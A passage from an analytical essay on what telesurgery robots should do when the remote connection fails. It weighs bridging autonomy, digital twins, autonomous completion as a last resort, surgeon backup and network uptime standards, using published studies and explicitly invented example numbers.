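| Right grasper opens | 0.33 | On the new pole |

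The whole transfer takes about 22 seconds. If the connection fails one second into the first approach, about 21 seconds of movement remain. The controller predicts the surgeon's commands for the first two seconds, then follows learned patterns for the other 19. During that time it picks up the peg, passes it from one instrument to the other and puts it down.

The robot does a lot of autonomous work to reach a safe state, and in this example that work is unnecessary. Roodabeh and Alemzadeh define the safe state as a completed transfer, with every peg standing on its own pole, both instruments in view and nothing colliding. One second into the approach, the grasper is empty and the peg is still on its original pole, so every part of the definition is already satisfied except the completed transfer. A controller designed to stop at the nearest suitable point would have stopped there, but this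 one starts a task that the surgeon was only about to start.

Even later in the transfer, stopping does almost no harm, which weakens the case for continuing. If the grasper stops with a peg in its jaws, it can hold the peg until the connection returns without causing any bleeding. The exercise is useful for testing whether software can follow a surgeon's path, but stopping carries so little risk here that the exercise cannot show that completing a step is safer.

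The paper describes no way for the surgeon to regain control if the connection comes back while the robot is following the learned patterns. The robot completes the transfer, enters the protective stop and waits for the surgeon to reset it. If the controller works as described, an outage lasting slightly more than two seconds would commit the robot to 19 seconds of movement on its own. If the connection returned six seconds into the outage, the surgeon would see the robot lifting the peg and have to watch for another 15 seconds.

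Handing control back at once could also cause trouble. Zhang and colleagues found that participants made small movements during an outage to check whether the robot was responding again, so the position of the surgeon's hands may no longer match that of the instruments. It would be better to restore the picture and a stop command immediately, then let the surgeon take over after lining up the hand controls. The staff at the table should also have a stop button, since they can see the patient throughout. These changes don't require better autonomy, and both seem essential before anyone uses such a system on a patient.

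### What the tests measured

Roodabeh and Alemzadeh evaluated the system on two sets of recordings of people performing peg transfers. The first set contains 48 trials by eight people on a da Vinci robot, with three transfers in each trial. They trained the software on 40 of these trials and tested it on the other eight, then repeated this with different trials left out. They used the second set, 15 trials by two engineering researchers on an open research robot called the Raven, only to test the complete system. For both sets, they simulated a network that dropped packets and compared the resulting path with the one the person had taken.

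When 50% of packets were lost and nothing replaced them, the instrument strayed up to about 26 mm from the intended path. A Kalman filter, which extrapolates from the last known position, speed and acceleration, still left errors of 6 to 11.7 mm during approaches and withdrawals because it cannot predict a change of direction. The transformer kept the error below 4.5 mm at 50% loss and below 2 mm at losses up to 25%.

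The paper's abstract gives a lower figure, 3.62 mm at 50% loss, but that number comes from the comparison of timers, which used 25% loss. The paper therefore has two results for 25% loss, below 2 mm and 3.62 mm. They probably differ because the timer comparison also added delay and required the software to detect each loss itself. A real system would have to detect losses too, so 3.62 mm is probably the more realistic figure for 25% loss. The paper has no comparable figure for 50%.

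The 26 mm figure probably exaggerates the danger of doing nothing, because it comes from a surgeon's recorded movements, which cannot change in response to the robot. A live surgeon who still had a picture would see the instrument lagging and either move further to compensate or stop.

For complete outages, the researchers cut the connection at random points in each basic movement, 30 times per movement, and let the software finish the transfer. On the da Vinci recordings, the average error was 3.85 mm when the outage began as a grasper approached the peg and about 1 mm when it began as a grasper withdrew. The Raven errors were similar, at 4.20 mm and about 1 mm. The abstract reports an improvement of up to 60% over either recovery method alone, but that figure applies only to the comparison with the transformer. The improvement over the learned patterns alone was 11% to 37% on the da Vinci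 recordings. In a long outage, most of the accuracy comes from the learned patterns, and the transformer's two seconds of prediction improve it somewhat.

Average errors of 1 to 4 mm are good for a pegboard, but near a large vessel, errors of that size could make an instrument touch the vessel wall, and the worst errors may be much larger than the average. The measurement also aligns the two paths before comparing them, so it does not count moving at the wrong speed as an error. A path can also match the surgeon's closely even though the grasper closes just beside the peg. A success rate on a working robot would be a better measure of whether it can complete the step than a distance in millimetres.

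Roodabeh and Alemzadeh acknowledge that they did not test the system on soft tissue and that no surgeon used it in real time, so nobody knows how smooth the transitions would feel. They also point out that peg transfer follows a single sequence. Once the robot has lifted the peg, the only sensible next step is to pass it across. After cutting tissue, a surgeon might seal a small vessel, place a clip, cut further or stop to look. The software would have to choose among these, and it would then be making a surgical decision rather than just finishing a movement. They plan to test suturing next.

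### Other ways to get through an outage

Several simpler designs address short interruptions. Ishida and colleagues, in *Semi-Autonomous Assistance for Telesurgery Under Communication Loss* (2023), tested assistance entirely in simulation, with random outages of up to three seconds. The Kalman filter in the comparison above is an enhanced version of theirs. Lashari (2025), in *Predictive Position Estimation for Remote Surgery under Packet Loss*, used a type of transformer to estimate the robot arm's position from recorded surgical exercises, and reports accuracy above 90% across a range of network conditions. Both approaches could smooth over brief gaps, but neither provides a plan for what the robot should do in a long outage.

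The opposite approach keeps the real robot still while the surgeon works on a digital twin, a simulation that mirrors the robot and its surroundings. *A Digital Twin for Telesurgery under Intermittent Communication* (Wang, Barragan and colleagues, 2024) describes one built for a da Vinci research robot. When the connection fails, the surgeon's picture freezes and a virtual instrument appears on top of it. The surgeon continues with that instrument while the software stores the movements. When the connection returns, the real robot replays them at double speed.

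This design is attractive because the robot only repeats movements a surgeon has made and never chooses its own. But the surgeon makes them while looking at an old picture. If a vessel has since started to bleed or the tissue has shifted, the robot will repeat a movement intended for the earlier scene. Wang, Barragan and colleagues say that a more advanced version should adapt the stored movements to the surroundings, which would bring back some of the autonomy the design avoids.

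Catching up also takes time, because the surgeon keeps working during the replay. After an outage of L seconds, the robot has to replay L seconds of stored movement plus whatever the surgeon adds in the meantime. At double speed, it covers 2t seconds of movement in t seconds, so it catches up when 2t = L + t, or t = L. It would need one second to catch up after a one-second outage, and three minutes after a three-minute outage like the one in the Wuhan liver series, with all the replayed movement based on what the surgeon imagined was happening. The method seems sensible for the short outages and fairly static scenes its designers intended it for.

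Their experiment compared the twin directly with stopping. Eight engineering students used the real robot to move three pegs across a board and back while the connection failed for about 0.8 seconds in every four. In one condition the hand controls locked during each outage, and in the other the students used the twin. The average time was 178.6 seconds with locking and 137.0 seconds with the twin, a reduction of about 23%. Outages took up only 20% of the time, so the students probably also lost time restarting after each lock. Two of the eight saved almost no time with the twin. Because of a technical problem, the robot replayed only movements made during the outages, which may have reduced the benefit. The result is good evidence that repeated locking disrupts people's work, but the study did not try to measure harm to patients.

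*RoboTwin* (2025) describes a related design in which the surgeon always controls a local twin, and so experiences very little delay. A second twin guards against the surgeon's mistakes and sends the positions of objects back to the first. This could make a poor connection more comfortable to use, but the surgeon would still need up-to-date information about the patient.

In another group of systems, software on the surgeon's side identifies the step the surgeon is performing and sends the robot its name, such as "lift" or "place", with a few details, instead of a stream of tiny movements. The robot then performs the step using its own cameras. In *SARTRES*, Rahman, Balakuntala and colleagues (2021) built such a system for peg transfer. By their measure, it cut the information the robot needed from the operator by more than 99%. If the connection failed partway through a step, the robot would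 already have its instruction, so it would finish the step and wait for the next one. The design would therefore provide bridging autonomy almost as a side effect.

Small errors multiply over a whole transfer, which in this system has seven steps. When the researchers gave the robot the correct labels, it completed each step about 98% of the time and the whole transfer 86.6% of the time, close to 0.98 multiplied by itself seven times. The software that recognised the surgeon's steps was right 91.5% of the time on average, but it labelled an entire transfer correctly in only 63.2% of trials. With recognition and execution combined, the robot completed 53.9% of transfers. Rahman and colleagues write that the system is likely to fail whenever it misidentifies a step, and propose that it refuse to act when unsure.

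These figures are from 2021, and recognition software has improved a great deal since then, so I would not read much into the exact percentages. But the chance of an error still grows with each step the robot completes on its own, so a level of reliability can be adequate for one more step and unacceptable over seven.

### Safe states inside a patient

A peg on a pole is an obvious safe state. Surgery has few equivalents, and whether the robot should continue depends on more than the position of the instruments. Let r be the harm the patient suffers per minute until the problem is under control. Let T be the time a person would need to bring it under control after the robot stopped, and t the time the robot would need. Let p be the chance that the robot makes a serious mistake on the way, and H the harm that mistake would do. Continuing is better when

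r(T − t) > pH

If the patient is stable, r is close to zero and the robot should stop. If a local surgeon can act at least as quickly as the robot, T − t is zero or less and the robot should stop. Bridging autonomy helps only when harm is growing and the robot can deal with it sooner than anyone in the room. Nobody has good figures for all five quantities in a real operation, but three cases show how the answer can change.

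If the connection fails during a stitch, the robot would rarely need to finish the whole stitch, and what happens when it stops depends on the stage. If the needle is still in the air, stopping is safe. If the needle is halfway through tissue that moves with the patient's breathing, the robot could push it through along the needle's curve, which takes a few seconds, or let go of it so that it moves with the tissue. Once the thread is through and slack, the patient can usually wait. A half-tied knot may loosen if the instruments let go, so it may be better to keep holding the thread.

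If a vessel is bleeding, speed matters more. *Construction of redundant communications to enhance safety against communication interruptions* describes a small experiment in which four surgeons operating remotely on pigs punctured a vein leading from the kidney. They stopped the bleeding in about 9 seconds on average by pressing on the hole. Stitching it closed took an average of 309 seconds from when they picked up the needle, with a range of 139 to 629 seconds.

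Suppose a surgeon at a second console could take control within a minute and then press on the vessel, making T about 70 seconds. A robot that stitched as fast as those surgeons would have a t of 309 seconds, so completing the stitch would leave the patient bleeding for longer than stopping would. A robot that pressed on the vessel and held still might control the bleeding a minute earlier than the second surgeon could. So the best bridging movement for a bleeding vessel is probably not the one the surgeon was making. But the robot would have to find the right spot, possibly under blood, and a bedside assistant who is already holding a suitable instrument may get there first.

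When surgeons remove part of a kidney, they usually clamp its artery with a small spring clip that stays on by itself. If the connection fails while the clip is on, the instruments can stop in a harmless position, but the kidney still goes without blood. To reach a safe state, the robot would have to finish cutting out the tumour, stitch the raw surface and remove the clip. If clamping takes 16 minutes, the median in the remote operations of Wang and colleagues, an outage six minutes in would leave about ten minutes of the most delicate work in the operation, which is hard to describe as completing the current step. Some surgeons remove the clip early, after a first layer of stitches. That would leave the robot less to do before it could stop, but it would still have to stitch the kidney.

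The harm from waiting may grow more slowly than surgeons once feared. *Renal functional outcomes after minimally invasive partial nephrectomy, single‐surgeon experience* notes that some recent studies found clamping time less important than how much healthy kidney remains. *The role of warm ischemia time on functional outcomes* followed patients from the randomised CLOCK trial, using kidney scans before surgery and six months after. Clamping for up to 10 minutes had no effect on kidney function. Longer clamping reduced function in proportion to the time, but by too little to matter clinically.

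If a local surgeon took five minutes to take over in the example above and then worked at the same pace, the artery would be clamped for 21 minutes in total. For a patient like those in the trial, with two kidneys, normal function and a tumour that was not too complex, that looks much safer than ten minutes of unsupervised cutting and stitching. A patient with only one kidney has more to lose, and the trial did not include such patients. For most patients, though, the need to limit clamping time is a better reason to arrange a fast handover than to let the robot continue on its own.

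To remove a gallbladder, the surgeon cuts the cystic duct, the narrow tube that connects the gallbladder to the main bile duct. Before cutting, the surgeon normally clips the duct shut on both sides of the intended cut. If the connection fails when the scissors are halfway through, the clips keep bile from leaking, and the patient can wait. Completing the cut would take about a second but would gain very little.

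Completing the step could also do great harm. One of the most feared mistakes in gallbladder removal is mistaking the main bile duct for the cystic duct. A surgeon who pauses halfway through a cut may have just noticed something wrong, and the command to pull the scissors back may have been lost when the connection failed. Software trained on ordinary operations would predict that the cut continues. Finishing it would turn a partial injury, which a surgeon may be able to repair fairly simply, into a complete division that needs major reconstruction. Here the robot should stop the blades and leave the duct alone until a surgeon has looked at it again.

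## The case for letting the robot finish the operation, and whether only as a last resort

Bridging autonomy works only if a local surgeon can then take over or the connection returns. If neither happens, the patient is still under anaesthetic with the operation unfinished. The only option left is autonomous completion, in which the robot performs all the remaining steps without a surgeon's commands.

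### The argument from the open patient

The argument for autonomous completion has five steps:

1. The operation has begun and the patient is open, so the team cannot leave things as they are.
2. The longer the patient waits, the more harm the waiting does.
3. No qualified human can take over in time.
4. The robot would probably do less harm by finishing than the patient would suffer by waiting.
5. Therefore the robot should finish the operation.

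The argument for letting the robot finish rests on the operation having already begun. Before the first cut, a hospital that distrusts its robot can postpone the surgery. Once a surgeon has cut off the blood supply to a length of bowel, doing nothing will also harm the patient, so anyone who wants the robot to hold still has to defend that choice too.

Waiting harms some patients much faster than others. ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, says each 10-minute delay in treating a stroke caused by a blocked artery in the brain adds 39 days of disability and about $10,000 in healthcare costs. If the harm grows steadily, an hour's delay adds 234 days of disability. An hour's delay does far less harm to a patient whose gallbladder is half detached and not bleeding, mostly through extra time under anaesthetic. The argument that harm grows with waiting is therefore strong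 for bleeding and blocked vessels, but weak for many of the operations that surgeons now perform remotely.

In a staffed hospital, the argument fails because a qualified human can take over. Fong and colleagues recommend having a local surgeon in the room or at least in the building. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the growing field of telesurgery* (2025) describes a prostate treatment in Abu Dhabi that a urologist controlled from Cleveland, 7,000 miles away, and a prostate removal in Angola that a surgeon controlled from Florida. Both had local specialists on site. In Abu Dhabi, the local urologist started the software and then handed control of the robotic arm to Cleveland. With a surgeon that close, the robot would have to do better than a conversion that could start within minutes.

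The argument is also weak where the local surgeon can only control bleeding, because that usually leaves enough time for a transfer. It is much stronger in a hospital with no surgeon and no way to move the patient. The American College of Surgeons warns that rural patients with a perforated bowel, or one getting too little blood, could die when the larger hospital has no surgical beds or no transport is available.

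### Battlefields

A wounded soldier may be hours from a surgeon, and an enemy may be jamming radio links. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has worked on this problem for about two decades. Its first attempt was the Trauma Pod, a portable operating room that a vehicle could carry close to the fighting. *Trauma Pod* (2009) says the aim was to treat, "autonomously or in a teleoperative mode", soldiers who might otherwise die before reaching a combat hospital. In the first phase, engineers carried out selected procedures on a dummy patient, with no people in the surgical area.

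The Trauma Pod was less autonomous than this suggests. Yip and Das explain that a remote surgeon did the operating through a robot similar to da Vinci, while machines replaced the staff around the table. One system built a three-dimensional model of the patient so the arms could move safely, and another took X-rays by passing over the body in a grid. A robotic scrub nurse changed instruments and delivered supplies when the surgeon asked aloud. Software recorded the supplies used and the time of each event.

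The Trauma Pod project automated every role in the operating room except the surgeon's. If the connection had failed during an operation on a real soldier, nobody would have been at the bedside to press on a bleeding vessel or remove the instruments. Such a design would need autonomous completion as a backup, but the engineers did not build it.

DARPA's *Medics Autonomously Stopping Hemorrhage (MASH)* (2025) invites companies and universities to join a current programme to build robots that find and stop bleeding inside the abdomen and pelvis without a remote surgeon. According to the document, about 24% of battlefield deaths in recent conflicts were potentially survivable, and torso bleeding that external pressure could not stop contributed to 60% of those. These figures imply that such bleeding contributed to about 14% of all battlefield deaths.

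A field medic would be present, but the software would locate the bleeding and decide whether and how to treat it. The programme's question-and-answer page, *Medics Autonomously Stopping Hemorrhage* (2025), states that the medic "cannot be relied upon to make surgical decisions". The medic would position the robot, change its tools and give blood or fluids. The robot could reach the bleeding through the blood vessels or through small cuts in the abdomen. It could also first slow the blood loss with a quick, crude measure and then close the damaged vessel more precisely.

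The case for doing this without a surgeon is that the patient may not reach one in time. Someone with advanced training can block a major artery by hand, but after about 90 minutes the organs beyond it may suffer permanent damage, and evacuation can take much longer.

DARPA wants the robot to stop the bleeding for at least 48 hours so that the soldier can reach a surgeon, which is a more modest goal than finishing an operation. The programme excludes other parts of emergency surgery, such as repairing a torn bowel, and injuries that kill within 30 minutes. The budget is about $32.4 million over three years. Teams will test their systems on large animals, and will design the portable version but not build it. DARPA will judge the systems mainly on how quickly they stop the bleeding and how much blood the animal loses before then, while a government team separately studies survival over the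 48 hours.

### A robot for each kind of absence

The research that comes closest to a last-resort rule is *A Trimodal Framework for Robot-Assisted Vascular Shunt Insertion* (Dharmarajan, Panitch and colleagues, 2023). A temporary vascular shunt is a short tube that a surgeon slides into the ends of a severed vessel in an emergency, so that blood reaches the tissue beyond it until someone can make a proper repair. Inserting one normally takes a surgeon and an assistant. In the framework, the robot's role depends on whether a surgeon is with the patient, available remotely, or not available at all. When no surgeon is available, the robot inserts the shunt on its own.

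The group's project page, *Robot-Assisted Vascular Shunt Insertion with the dVRK Surgical Robot*, gives results for artificial vessels of different sizes, colours and materials. With a remote surgeon in control, every attempt succeeded. With no surgeon, the robot succeeded in 75% to 95% of attempts, depending on the vessel. With a surgeon on site, the success rate ranged from 65% to 100%, so having a surgeon there did not guarantee a better result. The remote surgeon did better than the robot alone on every type of vessel, which supports letting the robot work alone only when the connection fails.

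How bad a 75% success rate is depends on what happens when an attempt fails. If the shunt slips out, the robot can try again, and at least one of two independent attempts would succeed about 94% of the time. If a failed attempt tears the vessel, the second attempt is harder and the patient is worse off. The fit is also tight. In the group's simulated examples, the vessel is 15 mm wide inside and the larger shunt is 14 mm, which leaves half a millimetre on each side. The average errors of 1 to 4 mm that Roodabeh and Alemzadeh measured on a pegboard would be too large.

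A shunt is temporary, like DARPA's 48 hours without bleeding. In both cases the robot acts alone so that a surgeon can finish later. This weakens the last step of the argument from the open patient. Even when nobody can arrive in time, the argument may only justify letting the robot do enough for the patient to wait.

### Mars, orbit and the open sea

Space is the other common example. ASME's *Mechanical Engineers Prepare MIRA for the Next Frontier* describes a scenario in which MIRA, a small robot from Shane Farritor's group at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, one day repairs an astronaut's ruptured appendix on Mars by itself. Farritor says NASA and the US Army, which have both funded the robot, want surgery in "very, very remote and crazy places".

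A version of MIRA went to the International Space Station in 2024. According to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Surgical robot passes space test with flying colors* (2024), surgeons in Lincoln used it to cut rubber bands inside a box on the station. The robot also has a pre-programmed mode. Before the launch, Freethink's *NASA is sending a robot surgeon to the ISS* reported that it would spend two hours cutting rubber bands and sliding metal rings along a wire, and that an astronaut would only need to switch it on and off. Repeating a programmed sequence on rubber bands is much simpler than finding an inflamed appendix.

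Yuman Fong, who later led the consensus recommendations, watched the remote test. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln reported Fong's remark that if the astronauts ever needed surgeons, "it would take us less than a second to get there". That is true of the space station, but a radio signal to Mars takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes each way, depending on the planets' positions. A surgeon on Earth would see a blood vessel start to bleed at least three minutes late, and the response would take at least another three minutes to reach the robot.

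On Mars, then, even a perfectly reliable connection would be nearly useless for controlling instruments. The crew would need a surgeon on board or a robot that could operate alone from the first cut. Without a surgeon on board, no qualified human could take over, so a rule that allowed autonomy only in emergencies would allow it in every operation.

Ships are a less extreme case. Most carry no surgeon, and one in mid-ocean may be days from port and beyond helicopter range. But the crew would have to decide to start the operation, and they would often have another option. Antibiotics can treat many cases of appendicitis, at least until the patient reaches a hospital. Isolation alone doesn't justify autonomous surgery if a safer treatment can keep the patient alive until the ship reaches port.

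### Who defends autonomy, and who would forbid it

Yip and Das come close to making this argument. They write that when trained humans cannot reach the patient, "automation of surgically-relevant tasks is crucial". They add that full autonomy could bring good surgery to remote areas, though in 2017 they did not expect it soon. Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues mention lost connections directly in *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, where they want some autonomy "to compensate communication delays and interruptions in tele-surgery". That could mean anything from filling in a few missing commands to finishing the operation.

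In surgery, carrying on after the connection fails is only useful if the patient does better than with a pause. Engineers sometimes treat completing the task as the obvious goal, which makes sense for many robots. In *Prompt2Auto* (2025), for example, a laboratory robot arm detects that its remote operator has lost contact and continues the skill it was performing to "ensure task continuity".

The most ambitious supporters are at ARPA-H, and their case is about access to surgery and has little to do with outages. In *Final Report for the Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine* (2026), Tyler Best, who heads one of the agency's offices, asks, "What if we could perform surgery autonomously?" He argues that surgery depends on skilled practitioners whom patients in remote regions often cannot reach. In August 2026, the agency announced contracts for seven teams, worth up to $175.3 million over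 five years, according to Endovascular Today's *ARPA-H Funding Will Support Teams to Advance Robotics Stroke Interventions* (2026). Several teams are building robots to remove clots from the brain. The teams must show autonomous abilities in a laboratory model after two years, and entire procedures in realistic models, animals or human cadavers after five.

ARPA-H says that half of Americans live more than an hour from an advanced stroke centre, and that only about 12% of those who need a clot removed this way have it done. Its robots would therefore be a routine service in places without specialists. None of these supporters argues that a robot should finish an abdominal operation when a capable surgeon is immediately available.

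At the other extreme, some people would allow no full autonomy, at least for now. *The Bot is Up!* (Jones and Bramstedt, 2026), by a paediatric surgeon and a bioethicist, applies the precautionary principle, which it sums up as "better safe than sorry". It argues that "a surgeon-in-the-loop remains ethically necessary for patient safety" and that the surgeon must be able to override or stop the robot at all times. In one of its fictional cases, a robot operating with no surgeon watching misses a treatable tumour next to the area it is operating on, and six months later the tumour is much larger.

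This is a good reason not to send the surgeon away, but it is less helpful once the surgeon has gone. Jones and Bramstedt want robots to report when they are unsure what to do, but during an outage in a place without a surgeon, nobody qualified would receive the report. The precautionary principle also gives no clear answer when every option is dangerous, since leaving a patient to bleed is not cautious either.

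### The dilemma of the emergency robot

The last-resort rule is a compromise between these positions: the robot may act alone only when no qualified human can take over in time. The rule faces a dilemma. If the robot is safe enough to finish an operation in an emergency, when conditions are at their worst, it is surely safe enough for ordinary operations too, and if it isn't safe enough for those, nobody should trust it in an emergency.

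Whether the robot is safe enough depends on the alternative as well as on the robot. Medicine has other treatments that are acceptable only when the alternative is worse. A tourniquet stops all blood flow to a limb, and DARPA notes that leaving one on for more than about two hours brings a significant risk of amputation. Medics still use tourniquets because a soldier can bleed to death in minutes, but that doesn't justify using them on small cuts.

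A simple comparison of expected harm makes the same point. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Situation | Best alternative to the robot | Patients seriously harmed by the alternative | Patients seriously harmed if the robot finishes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage in a staffed hospital | Conversion by a local surgeon | 2% | 5% | Conversion |
| Outage with the nearest surgeon six hours away | Waiting | 40% | 5% | Robot |
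| Ordinary operation with a working connection | The remote surgeon continues | 1% | 5% | Remote surgeon |

With a 5% rate of serious harm, the robot is the wrong choice in two of the three situations and clearly the right one in the third. Routine use has to meet a stricter standard because the alternative is a working surgeon. With these numbers, the robot would have to cut that rate to 1% to match the surgeon.

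Most real cases would fall between an immediate conversion and a six-hour wait. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the risk rises steadily from 2% if a surgeon takes over at once to 40% if the surgeon takes six hours. After a wait of h hours, it is

risk = 2% + 6.33% × h

This reaches the robot's 5% after about 28 minutes. If a surgeon can be there sooner, the team should wait; otherwise, the robot should finish. Real risks rarely rise at a constant rate. A bleeding patient can suffer most of the harm in the first few minutes, whereas a stable patient may suffer hardly any for an hour. A hospital would need a separate estimate for each type of operation, and probably for each stage.

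The last-resort rule also limits how many patients a hidden fault can harm. Robots that operate alone every day could repeat the same error in many hospitals before anyone noticed. Fewer people would be harmed if robots acted alone only a few times a year, though the fault would also take longer to find.

### Too few emergencies to learn from

The comparison assumes that someone knows the robot's rate of serious harm. A robot that worked alone only in emergencies would make that rate very difficult to measure. If the true rate is p, the chance of n operations in a row without serious harm is

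(1 − p)^n

To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 5%, we need this chance to be under 5% when p is 0.05, which takes 59 operations in a row without serious harm. Showing that the rate is below 1%, the level needed for routine use in the table, would take 299. If the robot had to finish alone in one of every 200 remote operations (another invented figure), collecting 59 such cases would take about 11,800 remote operations, many times the several hundred that surgeons have reported so far.

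How much evidence is needed also depends on the alternative. If waiting seriously harms 40% of patients, six consecutive operations without serious harm would be enough to show, at the same level of confidence, that the robot does better. Justifying a last-resort system could therefore take much less data than justifying a routine one, provided the six operations resembled the next emergency.

A robot's record in planned operations would probably make it look safer than it is after an outage, because an outage can happen with any patient and at any point in the operation. When the robot takes over, a vessel may be bleeding, scar tissue may have distorted the anatomy, and an instrument may be halfway through a cut that the surgeon was beginning to doubt. If a robot that harms 5% of patients in planned operations harms 15% after an outage, it is still better than the six-hour wait. But under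 the straight-line assumption above, it should then take over only if the nearest surgeon is more than about two hours away, instead of 28 minutes.

The best answer to both problems is supervised routine use, in which the robot would perform parts of ordinary operations while a surgeon watched, ready to take over. Every correction the surgeon made would provide data. Surgeons have worked with some robots this way for decades. Yip and Das describe the Probot, developed in London in 1991, which removed prostate tissue on its own while the surgeon held an emergency stop switch. Surgeons felt uneasy about having so little to do, and its developers moved on to a design that left the surgeon in control of the tool. ROBODOC, which also works under supervision, cuts a cavity in bone for an artificial joint and stops if the patient's leg moves.

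These machines mostly operate on tissue that doesn't move or follow a plan fixed in advance. Attanasio and colleagues regard the removal of tissue from a benign enlarged prostate as commercially solved by the AquaBeam robot, but they still class similar work in keyhole surgery as research. Soft organs that move, bleed and change shape are harder to operate on. Axel Krieger, whose group at Johns Hopkins University is developing a robot to remove gallbladders, told Medical Design Briefs that it had so far worked only on tissue "from a butcher shop" and that tests on live animals would follow.

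American Friends of Rambam reports that Jeff Jopling, a surgeon who works with Krieger, compares the process to surgical training, in which trainees master one task at a time before performing a whole operation. Trainees practise while a senior surgeon is available, so the comparison supports letting the robot do some tasks on its own even when the connection is working.

Supervision can also make autonomy acceptable earlier. If the robot alone would seriously harm 5% of patients and a watching surgeon prevented four out of five of those injuries, 1% of patients would still be seriously harmed, the same as for the remote surgeon in the table. Surgeons might not prevent that many, and they might do worse after months of watching a machine that rarely makes mistakes.

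Ordinary supervised operations would still not test the most important moment in an outage, when the robot takes over a half-finished task. Hospitals could test this by having the surgeon let go of the controls at a randomly chosen point in a suitable operation, as if the connection had failed. The robot would continue, and the surgeon would take back control at the first sign of trouble. Patients would have to consent beforehand, and animal experiments should come first. Hospitals should not rely on a robot even as a last resort until it has been tested in such handovers, however well it performs operations that it starts itself.

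### When a backup becomes a reason not to hire a surgeon

A last-resort rule can also be abused in a way that may look reasonable at the time. A hospital might buy an expensive robot that can finish operations alone. Local surgeons are expensive too, and hard to recruit, and in most years they never have to take over, so the hospital decides that it doesn't need one as backup. At the next outage, the rule permits the robot to finish because no qualified human can take over in time, even though the hospital chose not to have a surgeon available.

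Kusterbeck's article on what patients should know before remote surgery describes patients having procedures that their local team could not perform alone. The same motive could easily lead hospitals to offer remote surgery where the local team has no surgeon at all.

An invented example shows why the saving would not justify the harm to patients. Suppose a group of hospitals performs 1,000 remote operations. In 10, the connection fails and does not return in time. In another 10, something else goes wrong that the robot cannot handle, such as a broken motor or severe scarring. With local surgeons, all 20 patients have a conversion, and at a 2% rate of serious harm, 0.4 patients are seriously harmed on average. Without local surgeons, the robot finishes the 10 operations interrupted by an outage and harms 0.5 patients on average. The other 10 patients have to wait for a surgeon from elsewhere,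 and 4 of them (40%) suffer serious harm.

The total rises from 0.4 to 4.5, and nearly all of the increase comes from emergencies unrelated to the network. Even if the software were excellent at handling outages, doing without surgeons would still be a mistake.

Defenders of the surgeon-free hospital reasonably answer that in some places the realistic alternative is no operation. A patient with a perforated bowel who can't be moved would be right to accept a robot with a high failure rate. But a patient who needs a prostate removed can usually travel to a hospital with a surgeon, or the surgeon can travel to the patient.

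The availability of a qualified human should be checked when the hospital schedules the operation, and again if the connection fails. If the hospital could have provided a surgeon on site but chose not to, the robot may still be the best option once the patient is open, and disabling it on principle would be cruel. But the hospital should not have started the operation, and a regulator who looked only at the moment of the outage would miss that.

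### Closing up early, or waiting a little longer

Besides finishing the operation or waiting, the robot could do part of the remaining work, an option that the argument from the open patient omits. Trauma surgeons do this when a patient is too unstable for a long operation. They stop the bleeding, limit any contamination, cover the wound and come back a day or two later to finish. After an outage, a robot could similarly check for bleeding, leave a drain if necessary and withdraw its instruments. After a keyhole operation, a nurse or medic could close the small cuts in the skin.

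Closing up early avoids the steps in which a mistake would do the most damage, but the patient then needs a second anaesthetic and a second operation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that closing up seriously harms 2% of patients and the second operation harms another 1%. The total of 3% is lower than the 5% harmed if the robot finishes. Finishing would be better if the surgeon had already removed an organ and not yet reconnected what was left. It may also be better for a patient who is unlikely to survive a second operation, or who cannot reach a hospital where one is possible.

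The connection may also return, and a remote surgeon could then finish more safely than the robot. Take the straight-line risk from before, in which ten minutes of waiting adds about one percentage point of harm, and suppose that a remote surgeon who regained control would seriously harm 2% of patients. If q is the chance that the connection returns within those ten minutes, waiting and then letting the robot finish if necessary gives an expected harm of

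1.06% + 2% × q + 5% × (1 − q)

This is below 5% when q is more than about 0.35. With these numbers, the team should wait ten minutes if the connection has better than roughly a one-in-three chance of returning in that time. If a robot had begun to cut during an interruption as short as the one in the Wuhan liver series, it would have put the patient at unnecessary risk.

The choice can be less stark if the surgeon can regain control partway through. The robot could begin with steps that a surgeon can easily undo, such as clearing blood from the view or holding tissue aside, and postpone irreversible ones, such as dividing a duct. If the connection returned, the surgeon could still decide whether and how to take the postponed steps. The case for letting the robot go further would grow stronger the longer the connection stayed down.

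## How often connections fail and what harm an interruption does

Whether a robot should be able to continue on its own depends partly on how often it would need to. If outages are very rare and short, the software for continuing alone complicates every operation and helps almost nobody. If outages are common, or some last for many minutes, a robot that can only stop will eventually do so when stopping could harm the patient.

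### What 99.999% uptime allows

The consensus conference reported by Fong and colleagues recommends 99.999% network uptime, which hospitals should achieve through constant monitoring, duplicate routes and automatic switching between them. Total latency should be under 300 milliseconds and ideally under 200, with little or no jitter and almost no packet loss. The network must also guarantee enough bandwidth for the whole operation. The panel supported this standard with 92% agreement and rated the evidence as moderate.

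A year has 525,600 minutes, so 99.999% uptime allows about 5.3 minutes of downtime a year. What this means for one patient depends on how long each outage lasts. Suppose that every outage lasts one minute, that outages happen at random times, and that the surgeon has only one line. The chance that an operation meets at least one outage is then

P = 1 − e^(−(1 − A)T/d)

where A is the uptime as a fraction, T the length of the operation and d the length of each outage. For a three-hour operation, (1 − A)T/d is 0.00001 × 180 / 1 = 0.0018, so P is about 0.18%, or one operation in 560. At 99.9% uptime, the network is down for almost nine hours a year and P rises to about 16%.

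The length of the outages matters as much as the uptime. This table gives the chance that a three-hour operation meets at least one:

| Uptime | Outages of 2 seconds | Outages of 1 minute | Outages of 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.999% | 5% | 0.18% | 0.02% |
| 99.99% | 42% | 1.8% | 0.18% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 16% | 1.8% |

A network could therefore meet the standard and still interrupt one operation in 19 for two seconds. It could also meet the standard with a single five-minute outage in a year, even if that outage came in the middle of liver surgery. The recommendation sets no maximum length for an outage, which is strange because a surgeon can easily wait out two seconds but may not be able to wait out five minutes.

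The assumption of random timing is also doubtful. Engineers can test the line just before an operation and postpone maintenance until afterwards, which should make a failure less likely than in an average hour. But people moving around the equipment during an operation can knock out a cable, which is less likely when the room is empty.

### Why a second line may not help

If two lines with 99.9% uptime failed independently, both would be down at the same time for only about 32 seconds a year. In theory, they would easily beat the standard if switching between them were instant.

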